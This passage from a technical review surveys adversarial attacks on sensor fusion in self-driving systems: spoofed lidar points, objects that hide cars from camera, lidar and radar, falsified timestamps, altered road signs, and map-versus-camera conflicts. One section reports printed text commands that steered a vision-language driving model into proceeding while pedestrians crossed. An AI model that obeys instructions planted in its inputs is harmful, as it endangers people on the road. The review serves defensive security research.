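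The researchers also tried a printed pattern on a closed road. They photographed three people there and replaced the front-camera images in 30 recorded frames with these photographs, leaving the lidar data unchanged. The average detection score for the three people fell from 0.672 to 0.217. No vehicle drove in this test, and when the researchers varied the recorded scene, the road pattern worked only at close range.

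### False lidar points and the frustum attack

Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, attacked only the lidar. Their attacker had no knowledge of the detection model, which makes the attack more realistic than those of Park and Cheng. They first added false lidar points to make a car appear where there was none, without regard to what the camera showed. This often fooled three lidar-only models when the false car was close ahead. Against three of the four fused models in the same test, it generally succeeded less than 5% of the time. The fourth, EPNet, was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

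The lidar data contained a car, but the image showed an empty road. The fused models usually detected no car, which is how fusion should behave under premise 1.

The researchers then changed the attack so that the data from the two sensors no longer conflicted. A single image does not measure distance, so a box that software draws around a car in the image corresponds to a pyramid of space that starts at the camera and widens with distance. A section of this pyramid is a frustum, which gives the frustum attack its name. The false lidar points lie within a real car's frustum but at a different distance. They line up with the car when seen from the camera, so the network can match the real image of the car to the false distance. It may then report a second car, lose the real one, or place the real one in the wrong position.

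Hallyburton and colleagues tested three lidar-only systems and five fused systems, and all eight were vulnerable. The researchers could make a false car appear for nearly 100% of cars between 15 and 40 metres away. That figure is not an attack success rate, because they counted a car as attackable if at least one of many variations of the attack worked, whereas a real attacker could try only a few on a passing vehicle. By the same measure, they could hide about half of the cars at 35 metres from every model except EPNet.

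The eighth system was Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, which uses late fusion. When Hallyburton and colleagues fed it altered lidar data from a driving simulator, Apollo detected a nearby object that did not exist, braked hard and stopped in its lane, even though it had separate camera and lidar results to compare. In a physical test, the researchers placed false points at chosen distances in a lidar unit's data. Both the unit and the attacking device were stationary, and aiming at a moving vehicle is considerably harder.

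Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, hid real cars from another fused model, MVX-Net, by adding false lidar points. Between 39 and 99 of 100 cars in the KITTI data went undetected, depending on how many points they added. MVX-Net attaches image features to each lidar point before it looks for objects, so false points also get genuine image features, and the network has no separate camera result to check them against. The attack was simulated, the attacker knew the model, and Yang and colleagues did not test a lidar-only model for comparison.

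### Cameras combined with radar

Zhou and colleagues tested five camera-radar models on nuScenes. Two detect objects, and three estimate the distance to each part of the scene. The researchers corrupted either the camera or the radar data, never both. The table gives the results for the strongest vertical blur of the image, a 200% error in the radar distances, and the loss of 70% of the radar points.

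| Model | Camera blurred | Radar distances wrong | Radar points missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT (detection, higher is better) | 0.363 → 0.272 | 0.380 → 0.365 | 0.380 → 0.370 |
| CRN (detection, higher is better) | 0.473 → 0.354 | 0.575 → 0.530 | 0.575 → 0.559 |
| RC-PDA (distance error, lower is better) | 0.83 → 2.28 | 0.88 → 1.07 | 0.88 → 0.92 |
| Cam&mmWave (distance error, lower is better) | 2.04 → 10.42 | 2.04 → 2.31 | 2.04 → 2.09 |
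| DORN (distance error, lower is better) | 2.38 → 10.33 | 2.26 → 2.64 | 2.26 → 2.31 |

Both detection models lost about a quarter of their score when the image was blurred, and less than 3% when most of the radar points were missing. For Cam&mmWave, blur multiplied the average distance error by five, while the false radar distances raised it by 13%. Most of the models start from different scores in the camera and radar tests, so the percentages are safer to compare than the raw differences. Very small changes mean little, since adding 10% more radar points, all false, slightly improved both detection models.

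A model whose output barely changes when it loses 70% of its radar points makes little use of radar, so the radar can do little to correct a false camera image. This low reliance on radar explains both the models' robustness to radar attacks and their weakness to camera attacks.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because no common scale equates a given amount of blur with a given share of missing radar points. Zhou and colleagues also used general disturbances, such as blur, lens distortion and scattered false points, instead of searching for the input that would most harm each model. Since the frustum attack was much more effective than carelessly placed lidar points, a more careful radar attack might do more damage than these figures suggest. The study includes no camera-only model under the same blur, so it cannot show whether adding radar helped.

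### More robust than one sensor, but not robust

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) provides the most direct comparison. It tests four versions of the YOLOv4 object detector, all trained on Waymo's public driving data. One used only images, one used only lidar, and two used both. One of the fused versions merged the raw data. The other merged features before the final detection step, which is labelled late fusion in the paper but is intermediate fusion in the terms used above.

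Without an attack, the version that merged raw data scored 0.361 and the version that merged features scored 0.350, compared with 0.322 for images alone and 0.238 for lidar alone. Wang and colleagues attacked one sensor at a time, either across its whole input or only in the areas that contained cars. The fused versions usually scored higher than the single-sensor version under the same attack. Merging raw data worked clearly better than merging features when the attack covered the whole image, and otherwise the two performed about equally.

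This is compatible with Park and Cheng, because a fused model can do better than a single-sensor model under the same attack and still be defeated by an attack on one sensor. Wang and colleagues tested for the first result, and Park and colleagues tested for the second. The following table includes only experiments with the same attack on both kinds of model.

| Attack | Single-sensor model | Fused models |
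|---|---|---|
| Small changes to the image or lidar data (Wang) | Usually the lower score | Usually the higher score |
| False lidar points in empty space (Hallyburton) | Often fooled at close range | Under 5% success against three of four |
| False lidar points in a car's frustum (Hallyburton) | Nearly every car at 15 to 40 metres attackable | The same |
| Pattern on a car (Cheng) | Score falls 90% | Score falls 79% on average |
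| Pattern on the road (Cheng) | Hardly any change | Two models fall 57% and 38%, four hardly change |

Fusion helps most against an attacker who ignores the other sensor. It helps much less against a pattern optimised for the specific fused model, and hardly at all when the false data match the other sensor's data. Premise 1 is an absolute claim, so a fused model can resist attacks better than a single sensor and still not satisfy it. A detection score of 0.156 is no better for the vehicle than 0.095 if both are below the threshold for reporting a car.

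Wang's result also calls for caution. The researchers tested 202 Waymo images and scored boxes drawn in the image, whereas a vehicle needs positions in three dimensions. Park and colleagues also criticised earlier work by the same group for adapting existing single-sensor models instead of using a purpose-built fusion model, and for reaching lower accuracy than AVOD. But building all the versions from one detector makes the comparison fair. Cheng's comparison is less controlled, because BEVFormer differs from the fused models in more than the missing lidar.

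### Training a fused network on attacks

Adversarial training is the usual way to make a neural network harder to fool. During training, software repeatedly searches for the change to the input that causes the largest error, then adjusts the network to reduce that error. For a camera-lidar model with weights *θ*, the aim is

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over *δ*꜀, *δ*ₗ of *L*(*f*(*x*꜀ + *δ*꜀, *x*ₗ + *δ*ₗ; *θ*), *y*) ]

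where *x*꜀ and *x*ₗ are now the full camera and lidar inputs, *δ*꜀ and *δ*ₗ are the changes an attacker makes to them within a fixed limit, *y* is the correct answer and *L* measures the error. Training on one channel keeps the other *δ* at zero. Joint training allows both to vary.

Wang and colleagues found that training on attacks against one channel often did harm. After training on attacks that covered the whole image, the version that merged raw data scored 0.200 on normal images, down from 0.361. It also became less robust to image attacks, except for those so strong that every version failed. The trained networks drew very large boxes around cars, which no longer showed where the cars ended. Robustness to lidar attacks also fell sharply. Training on attacks limited to the areas with cars did less harm.

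Training on corrupted images may have made the network more vulnerable to lidar attacks by teaching it to rely more on lidar. That would not explain why resistance to image attacks also fell. The training method may be part of the problem, since Wang and colleagues used a fast approximation of the search for the most damaging change. Accuracy also fell less on KITTI, where the same kind of training lowered the same version's score from 0.478 to 0.411.

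Joint training worked better, but the improvement was small. The version that merged raw data became more robust to attacks on the whole image or all of the lidar data. But every trained version was weaker than the original against lidar attacks limited to cars, which are closer to what someone could do on a road.

Park and colleagues had more success with AVOD. They trained it in several ways and measured how often their image attacks still worked on vehicles.

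| Defence | Hiding attacks that succeed | Appearing attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 89% |
| Training on distorted images, such as fog and snow | 92% | 85% |
| Training objective designed for noise in one sensor | 87% | 81% |
| The same objective with a new fusion layer | 80% | 39% |
| Adversarial training | 63% | 51% |

Adversarial training and the two defences designed for noise lowered the model's accuracy. The new fusion layer was best at stopping false objects, and adversarial training was best at keeping real ones visible, but hiding attacks still succeeded in 63% of cases against the best defence. Training on bad weather hardly helped, so good performance in fog is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker.

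### Weighting sensors by their reliability

Instead of hoping that training produces the right balance, designers could have the software estimate each sensor's reliability as the vehicle drives. Zhou and colleagues propose a design of this kind. The software would estimate the uncertainty of each sensor and compare the two sensors' distances for the same object with

*e* = |*d*꜀ − *d*ᵣ| / (*σ*꜀ + *σ*ᵣ)

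where *d*꜀ and *d*ᵣ are the distances from camera and radar and *σ*꜀ and *σ*ᵣ are their uncertainties. (The paper adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) If the camera puts a car at 40 metres with an uncertainty of 2, and the radar puts it at 25 metres with an uncertainty of 1, then *e* is 5, a clear conflict. The software would use *e* and the uncertainties to set a weight for each sensor, and the weights always add up to 1. If one sensor became very unreliable, the vehicle would switch to a mode that relies mainly on the other.

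This addresses the weakness that Zhou and colleagues measured, because the fusion would no longer favour the camera. However, they leave building and testing the design to future work. They also acknowledge that an attacked sensor can report a wrong result with high confidence. In the example, if the attacker moved the car only to 28 metres and the camera's uncertainty stayed at 2, *e* would be 1, which ordinary noise could also produce.

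Another difficulty is that *e* is the same whichever sensor is wrong. Because the weights add up to 1, an attack that makes the good sensor look unreliable gives the corrupted one more influence. To identify the wrong sensor, Zhou and colleagues suggest predicting the current scene from earlier frames and the vehicle's own motion, then checking which sensor departs from the prediction.

Such a comparison would reveal a sudden false reading but might miss a gradual one. Hallyburton and colleagues tested a simpler check of this kind, a tracking filter that rejects any detection too far from an object's predicted path. They set its threshold to accept 99% of genuine readings. In one recorded scene, they used the frustum attack to create a false car that appeared to accelerate towards the vehicle, and the filter accepted eight of ten false detections. In another, they made a real car ahead seem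 to pull away, which could lead adaptive cruise control to speed up towards it.

### Checks that compare the sensors

A consistency check can also run outside the fusion network and look for contradictions in its inputs. Hallyburton and colleagues discuss LIFE, a defence from 2021 that compares camera and lidar data in three ways. It matches the objects that each sensor detects, checks selected points in the image against lidar distances, and uses trained models to predict what each sensor should report. Its developers tested it against false lidar points placed without regard to the camera data, and it detected them well.

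Hallyburton and colleagues argue from the design of LIFE that the frustum attack should pass all three tests, though they did not run LIFE against it. The object test compares positions as seen from the front, where the false points coincide with a real car. The test of selected points covers too few places to catch them, and the third test's predictions also use the front view. LIFE's developers reported that false points behind or very near a real object often escape detection, which supports this argument.

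Hallyburton and colleagues tested three defences that look for physical contradictions within the lidar data. One of them, CARLO, treats an object as false if many laser pulses seem to have passed through it. Between 92% and 100% of the successful frustum attacks got past CARLO, depending on the detection model, and about 90% got past a second defence, SVF. The third, Shadow-Catcher, examines the empty region that a solid object should leave behind it. It missed between 58% and 91% of the attacks on fused models and rejected at least 64% of the real objects. The researchers had to rebuild all three defences from published descriptions. Their results for Shadow-Catcher were worse than its developers' results, partly because they gave it the output of a detection model instead of the true positions of objects.

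CARLO also created a new weakness. An attacker can add false points that make laser pulses appear to have passed through a real car, which causes CARLO to remove the car from the results. In simulation, the attack succeeded more than 40% of the time against objects 50 metres away.

The result of Fawzi and colleagues explains why the frustum attack is hard to catch with one camera and one lidar unit. A system can tolerate one corrupted sensor only if at least three of its sensors would give different readings in the true state and the false one. Lidar can directly measure whether a car is 25 or 32 metres away, but a single camera can only infer this from cues such as the car's size. The attacker changes the distance but not the direction, so the two sensors still agree on the direction, and the check accepts a distance that only the lidar has measured.

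Radar and stereo cameras, which compare two views to measure distance, could supply the missing measurements. If a frustum attack affected only the lidar, radar and stereo cameras would form a majority against its false distances, provided the readings are precise enough and come from the same object. Zhou and colleagues propose a more limited check that compares only camera and radar. Their evaluation plan for such defences includes moderate disturbances and types that were absent from the network's training. It should also include an attacker who knows how the check works, because LIFE had passed its tests before Hallyburton and colleagues designed an attack around the agreement it checks for.

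## Attacks that reach several sensors or what they share

Premise 2, that an attacker can reach only one source, is reasonable for a doctored sign. But an attacker can put a solid object on the road, which every sensor will measure. Sensors with separate hardware may still rely on the same clock. Even if every sensor works correctly, an attacker may be able to influence the software that decides what the vehicle does next.

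### One object that misleads several sensors

In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed objects that neither a camera-based nor a lidar-based neural network would detect. They started with a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and used an optimization program to make small changes to its surface. A change in shape affects both sensors because it alters where laser pulses land and how the object looks in an image.

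The researchers tested two camera networks and two lidar networks from Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system. They inserted the objects digitally into 100 recorded road scenes and counted an attack as successful only if both the camera network and the lidar network missed the object, since no rule for merging their results could then recover it. The altered cones and benches escaped detection in every scene, and the altered toy cars did so in 91% to 97% of scenes. Random changes of similar size succeeded only 8% of the time, so the effect came from the optimization rather than from simply denting the surface.

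In a driving simulator, Apollo stopped for an ordinary cone in all 100 runs and hit the altered one in all 100. The physical tests were more limited. With a lidar unit on a real car, the lidar network detected a full-size printed cube in one of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary box. Cao and colleagues tested camera and lidar together only on a miniature road, where both failed to detect the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions. They had full knowledge of the software and did not test radar or networks that merge features.

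A consistency check cannot expose this attack, because both sensors show an empty road. A defence has to make at least one network more robust. The best defence that Cao and colleagues tried, smoothing the input data, still let 66% of the attacks through.

An object that reaches both sensors can sometimes succeed by fooling only one. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) designed a single object to hide any car that carried it on its roof. They did not build the object, but inserted it digitally into recorded camera and lidar data. They counted an attack as successful if the system missed the car or detected a false object, which happened in 34.7% of cases on KITTI and 49.8% on XENITH, a larger set of recordings from North American cities.

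| Detector | What the object was designed to mislead | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | Lidar | 32.6% |
| Camera and lidar | Nothing (random shape and colours) | 9.2% |
| Camera and lidar | Lidar | 15.3% |
| Camera and lidar | Camera | 49.6% |
| Camera and lidar | Both | 49.8% |

Adding a camera halved the success of attacks through lidar but also let attackers target the image, which worked better. On these recordings, the fused detector was easier to fool than the lidar-only one. On KITTI, the two were almost equally easy to fool, at 34.7% and 33.2%.

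Training the network on such attacks and filtering noise from the image features cut the success rate on XENITH from 49.8% to 10.8% and barely reduced normal accuracy. That is much better than Park and colleagues achieved with AVOD, probably because the training had to cover only one kind of object in one place. The share of hidden cars fell from 43.2% to 3.6%, but attacks that created false objects fell only from 11.8% to 7.5%. Tu and colleagues warn that the protection may not extend to other attacks.

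### Adding radar

Radar should help against objects designed to fool cameras and lidar. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) tested an earlier rooftop attack on 100 KITTI scenes with simulated radar data added. The camera network detected only 1% of the cars and the lidar network 51%, but radar detected all of them. The attack never succeeded because the system reported a car if any sensor detected it.

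The researchers then designed small objects that reflect light, laser pulses and radar waves so that all three sensors miss a nearby car. In the same scenes, this attack hid 94% of the cars. They also tried it on a real test vehicle that drove towards another car on two chosen roads. Without the objects, each sensor detected the car in at least 97% of frames. With two objects, the camera detected it in 7%, lidar in 4% and radar in none. At least one sensor detected it in 10% of frames, so the attack succeeded in 90%.

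These failures are surprisingly close to what independent sensors would produce. If the camera misses the car in 93% of frames, lidar in 96% and radar in all of them, independent misses would coincide in 0.93 × 0.96 × 1.00, or 89%, of frames. Using three sensors gave little protection here because the attack had made each one very likely to miss the car.

The car was completely hidden at distances over 15 metres. Between 10 and 5 metres, at least one sensor detected it in 24% of frames, which may not be enough to make the automated vehicle brake. Obstacle-tracking software usually requires several detections within a short period, to avoid braking for false alarms. When Zhu and colleagues fed the perception results into Apollo's planning software, the simulated vehicle stopped 8 metres short of the car without the attack and collided with it under attack. The test drives reached only about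 32 km/h, and the attackers knew the detection software and the road in advance.

Zhu and colleagues also estimated how much fusion systems depend on each sensor. A late-fusion method depended fairly evenly on lidar, camera and radar, at 37%, 35% and 28%. BEVFusion, which merges camera and lidar features, depended 81% on lidar. Of the three camera-radar systems, one depended mainly on the camera, as Zhou and colleagues found for their models, but the other two depended 69% and 99% on radar. An attacker who knows the design may therefore need to mislead only one sensor, even in a vehicle with three.

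Retraining the detection software to be less sensitive to objects in the most damaging places lowered the attacks' success rate from 94% to 50%.

### A shared clock

Fusion software has to decide which camera frame belongs with which lidar scan. Cameras typically record 30 to 60 frames a second and lidar units 10 to 20 scans, so their data rarely come from exactly the same instant. The software usually pairs data by timestamp and accepts a pair if

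|*t*꜀ − *t*ₗ| ≤ *τ*

where *t*꜀ and *t*ₗ are the timestamps from camera and lidar and *τ* is the largest difference allowed. The software never sees the true recording times, *u*꜀ and *u*ₗ. If someone falsifies a timestamp, |*t*꜀ − *t*ₗ| can stay small while |*u*꜀ − *u*ₗ| grows. The error matters because traffic moves. At a closing speed of 100 km/h, an oncoming car comes 2.8 metres nearer in a tenth of a second.

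Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) studied this weakness in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* and named their attack DejaVu. The sensor data are genuine but their timing is wrong, so a defence that looks for false images or false lidar points won't detect the attack. In their tests on recorded drives, delaying the lidar data by one frame cut MVX-Net's detection score for cars by 88.5%, from 84.1 to 9.7 out of 100. In a separate model that tracks cars from frame to frame, delaying the camera data by three frames cut tracking accuracy by 73%.

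The score counts a car as missed if the software fails to detect it or places it too far from its true position. Delayed lidar data tend to put cars where they were a moment earlier, so the 88.5% is not simply the share of cars that went undetected, though misplacing a car is still dangerous.

Shahriar and colleagues attribute the damage to misalignment between the sensors, but their results suggest that out-of-date data also contributed. A one-frame camera delay misaligns the data too, yet it hardly affected MVX-Net. BEVFusion's score for cars fell by 7.4% when the camera was one frame late, by 65.6% when lidar was late, and by 89.2% when both were, even though the two streams then roughly matched each other. Old lidar data caused most of the harm to these detectors. A check that only compares camera with lidar could accept two equally old readings.

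Tracking accuracy fell by only 1.4% when camera and lidar were both late by the same five frames. Random delays of up to five frames, which also scrambled the order of events, reduced it by 60.5%.

The attack requires access to the vehicle's internal network. Shahriar and colleagues assume the attacker gets in through the diagnostic port, a remote software flaw or a component altered during manufacture. Once inside, the attacker disrupts the shared clock, changes timestamps on a sensor's computer or impersonates a sensor. The time protocol common in such networks has no built-in way to verify who is sending the time, so a malicious device can become the reference clock for all the others.

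Someone with this much access might have simpler ways to cause a crash. But controlling the clock requires less access than controlling every sensor, and it affects all of them at once. The researchers demonstrated the clock attack on a small bench network that replayed recorded data. In a separate simulation with Autoware, they impersonated the lidar units. The simulated vehicle hit an oncoming truck in one case and braked for a vehicle that had already passed in another. They did not test a real vehicle, where varying network delays could make the timing harder to control.

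They propose protecting the time itself with cryptographically signed timestamps, numbered messages and several independent clocks. Satellite time could be one of these. They also built a detector that learns how closely camera and lidar data normally match over three successive messages. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.97 and 0.99 on two datasets when the delay was constant, and 0.92 and 0.88 when it was random. At ten checks a second, even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

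### Printed text that changes the decision

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. DriveLM, for example, answers a chain of questions about the scene, such as whether there is a pedestrian, before it chooses an action. Such a model can read a sign and may treat the words as an instruction.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) exploited this with printed commands placed in the camera's view. An optimization program searched for wording and appearance that would change the model's decision across many images of a scene. The attack worked in up to 81.8% of attempts against DriveLM and, in the best case, at least 87% on a real robotic vehicle. It also worked against drone software, in up to 72.8% of attempts for emergency landing and 95.5% for object tracking.

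In one example, an attacker held up a sign with a command to drive on while people were crossing the road. DriveLM, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, correctly stopped. A sign with a second command also failed, but when the researchers changed its colours and kept its wording, DriveLM decided to proceed. The changed decision alone does not show whether the model failed to detect the pedestrians or detected them and proceeded anyway.

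Lidar data might have helped the model detect the pedestrians if it had overlooked them, but if it recognized them and followed the sign anyway, more sensor data would only have confirmed their presence. In the paper's formal description, the model receives a text prompt and one or more images, but no lidar or map data. The results therefore apply to decisions based on cameras alone, not to a robotaxi with a separate obstacle check.

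Such a check would have to act after the model's decision. A guardian system like the one Mobileye proposes could use lidar to detect people in the vehicle's path and reject the command to proceed. It would be less useful against a sign that made the vehicle stop or take another street, because those manoeuvres can be physically safe.

### What fusion costs the attacker

A defence can be worthwhile without stopping every attack if it makes attacks require more knowledge, closer access or greater precision, so fewer people can carry them out. The attacks tested in the experiments differ considerably in these requirements.

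| Attack | Knowledge needed | Access needed | Most realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| False lidar points in a car's frustum (Hallyburton) | No knowledge of the detection model | Precise aim at the lidar unit | Stationary lidar unit |
| Altered cone or box (Cao) | Both detection networks | The road | Lidar on a real car; both sensors in miniature |
| Rooftop object (Tu) | The fusion network | The car to be hidden | Recorded data |
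| Objects that mislead three sensors (Zhu) | The detection software and the chosen road | Space around the car to be hidden | Real test vehicle |
| False timing (Shahriar) | The sensors and network layout | The vehicle's internal network | Bench network |
| Printed text (Burbano) | The model's task and standing instructions | The camera's view | Real robotic vehicle |

In two direct comparisons, adding a sensor hindered the attack. With a camera present, Hallyburton and colleagues had to line up their false lidar points with a real car, and radar defeated the rooftop attack in Zhu's tests. Zhu's own attack worked in 94% of scenes after full optimization, but in only 1% with the objects in random places. The materials were cheap, so the main difficulty was working out where to put the objects.

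The attacker's need to know how the target system works is the least dependable of these barriers. Apollo and Autoware publish their software, and a leak could expose a proprietary system. An attacker also has to do the design work only once if many vehicles run the same software. Cao's objects still worked about 75% of the time against combinations of networks they were not designed for, although some of these combinations shared a network with the original target. Tu's rooftop object transferred less well, and its success rate fell to 17% or 18% when the researchers designed it on one dataset and used it on the other.

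Access and precision are harder to reuse from one attack to the next, because an attacker has to get into each new vehicle's network or prepare each new stretch of road. However, Zhu's attack tolerated small placement errors and worked about as well with the objects fixed to the target car, so precision is less of an obstacle to it than it first appears.

An attacker will also look for the cheapest route. If *C*₁ is the cost of corrupting one influential sensor, *C*₂ that of misleading all the sensors together, *C*₃ that of tampering with a shared part and *C*₄ that of influencing the decision directly, the cost of attacking the vehicle is

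*C* = min(*C*₁, *C*₂, *C*₃, *C*₄)

Adding radar may raise *C*₂ considerably without changing *C*. Cheng and colleagues attacked fused models through the camera alone because that was cheaper. If a single image can mislead a network, the difficulty of fooling three sensors offers little protection. It offers more in a late-fusion system that keeps the three results separate, provided that the clock and the decision software are at least as hard to attack.

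## Maps as a check on the camera, and how maps are corrupted

A stored map contains what surveyors recorded earlier, so an attacker cannot change it by sticking something on a sign. A second sensor on the same car lacks this independence. But the map can check the camera only if it records the same fact that the camera reports (premise 3) and that record is still correct (premise 4).

### What a stored map can confirm

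Whether a map can confirm a fact depends mostly on how long the fact stays true. *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (Wijaya, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an industry consortium's scheme for sorting road information into four layers by how quickly it changes. The facts a vehicle needs fit into these layers roughly as follows.

| Fact | Typically changes within | Can a stored map confirm it? |
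|---|---|---|
| Lane layout, shape of the junction | Days or longer | Yes |
| Position of a sign or traffic light | Days or longer | Yes |
| Permanent speed limit | Days or longer | Yes, until the authority changes it |
| Road works, closed lanes, temporary limits | Hours | Only if someone updates the map in time |
| Fallen tree, badly parked car | Minutes | No |
| Colour of a light, other road users | Seconds | No |

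Speed limits are hard to classify because a permanent limit and a temporary one look alike to a camera but belong in different rows. Map formats also classify them differently. Wijaya and colleagues note that the NDS format groups speed limits and road signs with traffic conditions as volatile data.

A map is more useful against a hidden sign than against a fake one. If the map lists a stop sign at a junction and the camera detects none, the software can stop anyway, and the worst result is a needless stop. If the camera detects a stop sign that the map lacks, the sign may be fake, or road workers may have just put it up. Software that ignored every unmapped sign would also ignore temporary signs, which are the ones it most needs the camera to detect.

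The comparison also depends on the vehicle's position. Where a service road runs beside a motorway, a position error of 15 metres can make the software look up the speed limit for the wrong road. It would then compare a correct camera reading with a correct map entry for the other road.

### Speed limits from a camera and a map

Ordinary cars already make this comparison. Intelligent speed assistance shows the driver the current limit and warns, or eases off the accelerator, when the car exceeds it. The European Union has required the system in newly approved car models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. The driver can override it or switch it off for the trip.

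In a system that uses both a camera and a map, the camera software finds a speed limit sign and reads the number. It then decides whether the sign applies to this car, since some limits cover only lorries, one lane or wet roads. Meanwhile, the software looks up the map's limit for the car's position. If the two limits differ, a rule determines which one the system uses.

The map and the camera can each supply speed limits that the other misses. A lorry can block the camera's view of a sign, and many limits have no numbered sign at all, such as the general limit that begins at a town boundary. The map supplies the limit in both situations, while the camera can read signs for limits that are newer than the map.

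The EU's technical rules, in Delegated Regulation 2021/1958, allow cameras, map data and machine learning as inputs. A numbered sign on the road must take precedence over any other information in the vehicle, which settles most conflicts between inputs. Euro NCAP, a consumer body that gives new cars star ratings, cannot impose requirements, but it awards points for speed assistance. It accepts systems that use a camera, a map or both, and rewards those that handle conditional limits, such as limits for rain or certain hours.

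In the United States, many cars seem to have no second source to check the camera against. Wang and colleagues searched the manuals and websites of the 13 brands for which they had found sign-reading cameras. For 12 of them, they found no evidence that the car combined the camera with anything else.

### An altered sign and an out-of-date map

Suppose the true limit is 50 km/h and the map lists it correctly, but someone has altered the sign so that the camera reads 80. Under the European order of precedence, the car discards the map's correct value and adopts 80.

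Now suppose the authority has lowered the limit from 80 to 50 km/h and put up a new sign, but the map still lists 80. The same rule gives the right answer, while a rule that favoured the map would let the car drive 30 km/h too fast past whatever prompted the change. Always taking the lower value works in both situations but fails when the authority raises a limit.

| Rule | Altered sign: camera 80, map 50, truth 50 | Lowered limit: camera 50, map 80, truth 50 | Raised limit: camera 80, map 50, truth 80 |
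|---|---|---|---|
| Camera prevails | 80, too fast | 50, correct | 80, correct |
| Map prevails | 50, correct | 80, too fast | 50, too slow |
| Lower value prevails | 50, correct | 50, correct | 50, too slow |

The altered sign and the raised limit both produce readings of 80 from the camera and 50 from the map. No rule that uses only these two numbers can be right in both cases, as the proof by Fawzi and colleagues implies.

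Makers who tune their software on ordinary driving will tend to have it trust the camera over the map, because the camera is usually right when the two disagree. Suppose that, among places where the map lists 50, the authority has since raised the limit to 80 in one of 1,000, while the camera misreads a clean 50 sign as 80 in one of 10,000. When the camera reads 80 and the map lists 50, a genuine change is then ten times as likely as a misreading, so trusting the camera is right in ten cases out of eleven. If an attacker has altered a 50 sign to make the camera read 80, the software receives the same readings and makes the same choice, which is wrong every time. The one in 10,000 rate covers only chance misreadings of clean signs, so it does not apply to a sign that has been altered deliberately.

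The two possible mistakes also differ in how much harm they can do. With a one-second reaction and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 28 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 57 metres from 80. This is a reason to use the lower value, even when the higher one is more likely to be correct. But that rule also makes a denial-of-service attack easier, because someone who puts up a false 20 sign on a fast road can slow every car that obeys it, and the traffic behind may not expect them to slow down.

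### What happened when researchers tried sign attacks on cars people can buy

The best commercial evidence comes from cars that apparently had no map. Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They do not reveal which four, only that they are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

Wang and colleagues chose three published hiding attacks, each of which had worked on neural networks other than the one its designers used. None of the original teams had released code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from those teams. They designed each attack on two publicly available detectors, which gave six attacks, and printed versions of each for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign. One car read only stop signs, two read only speed limits, and one read both. Six attacks on each of these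 five pairings of car and sign made 30 combinations.

Two of the 30 worked (6.67%). Both made the same car miss the stop sign in all three runs. That car read the speed-limit sign correctly under every attack. In the original papers, the three attacks had fooled unfamiliar networks 51.6% of the time on average. One of the papers had also reported success against an unnamed commercial car, but that attack failed on all four models here.

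The two successes matter as much as the 28 failures. One came from an attack that worked every time on a car from a top-selling brand, although it had transferred to other research networks only 18.9% of the time. Commercial software was harder to fool than research networks in most combinations but easier in two, and nobody outside the companies can explain why.

### Remembering a sign until the car has passed it

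The way the cars store signs seems to be part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one or three seconds, removed the sign and waited for up to a minute before driving past the spot where it had stood. Three of the four models still treated the sign as present. Ordinary object tracking typically drops an object within three seconds, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its position, however long that took.

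The cars had to remember speed limits in this way because they showed a new limit only once they were level with the sign, when the camera could no longer see it. But this memory also means that an attacker has to make a false sign appear only once, while an attack that hides a real sign has to work throughout the approach.

Wang and colleagues turn this into a formula. Let *d* be the distance at which the camera can first detect the sign, *v* the car's speed and *t* the time the software needs to store a detection. The approach then contains *m* = *d*/(*vt*) separate opportunities. If an attack succeeds with the same probability *f* at each, its success over the whole approach is

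- Hiding: *f*ᵐ
- Appearing: 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵐ

The full version of the formula lets *f* vary with distance. Wang and colleagues applied it to printed attacks that they filmed outdoors and ran against research networks. The attacker had full knowledge of the network.

| Hiding attack on a stop sign | Average success per frame | Calculated success over the approach |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ (2018) | 56.8% | 6.6% |
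| SIB (2019) | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE (2022) | 47.5% | 5.2% |

SIB's designers also proposed an appearing attack. It worked only about a third as often per frame as their hiding attack, but its calculated success over the approach is 87.6%, nearly twice as high.

But memory cannot explain every failed attack on the road, because the one car that did not remember signs also resisted all six attacks on it. Its detector may have differed enough from the ones the attacks were designed on to protect it.

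The formula also suggests that the test conditions favoured the cars. For safety, Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph, so a car took about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres. At 30 mph it would take 3.7 seconds. If the software needs one second to store a sign, a hiding attack that works 80% of the time in each second would succeed less than 1% of the time at 5 mph, but about 44% of the time at 30 mph. The outcomes in successive seconds are not independent, so the true gap is probably smaller. Even so, the 6.67% success rate measured at 5 mph is not a reliable estimate of the rate in traffic.

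Wang and colleagues concluded that none of this resistance came from maps, because the signs stood on the roof of a car park, where no map would list them, and the team had found no evidence of fusion in any of the brands tested. The cars also displayed every unaltered sign on that roof, so none of them required a map entry before accepting the camera's detection, at least in a place without mapped signs.

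Maps and memory therefore both protect against attacks that hide a sign. Memory already makes such attacks difficult, and a map would make them harder still. Memory is a handicap against false signs, and a map is a weak defence against them because it also lacks genuine temporary signs.

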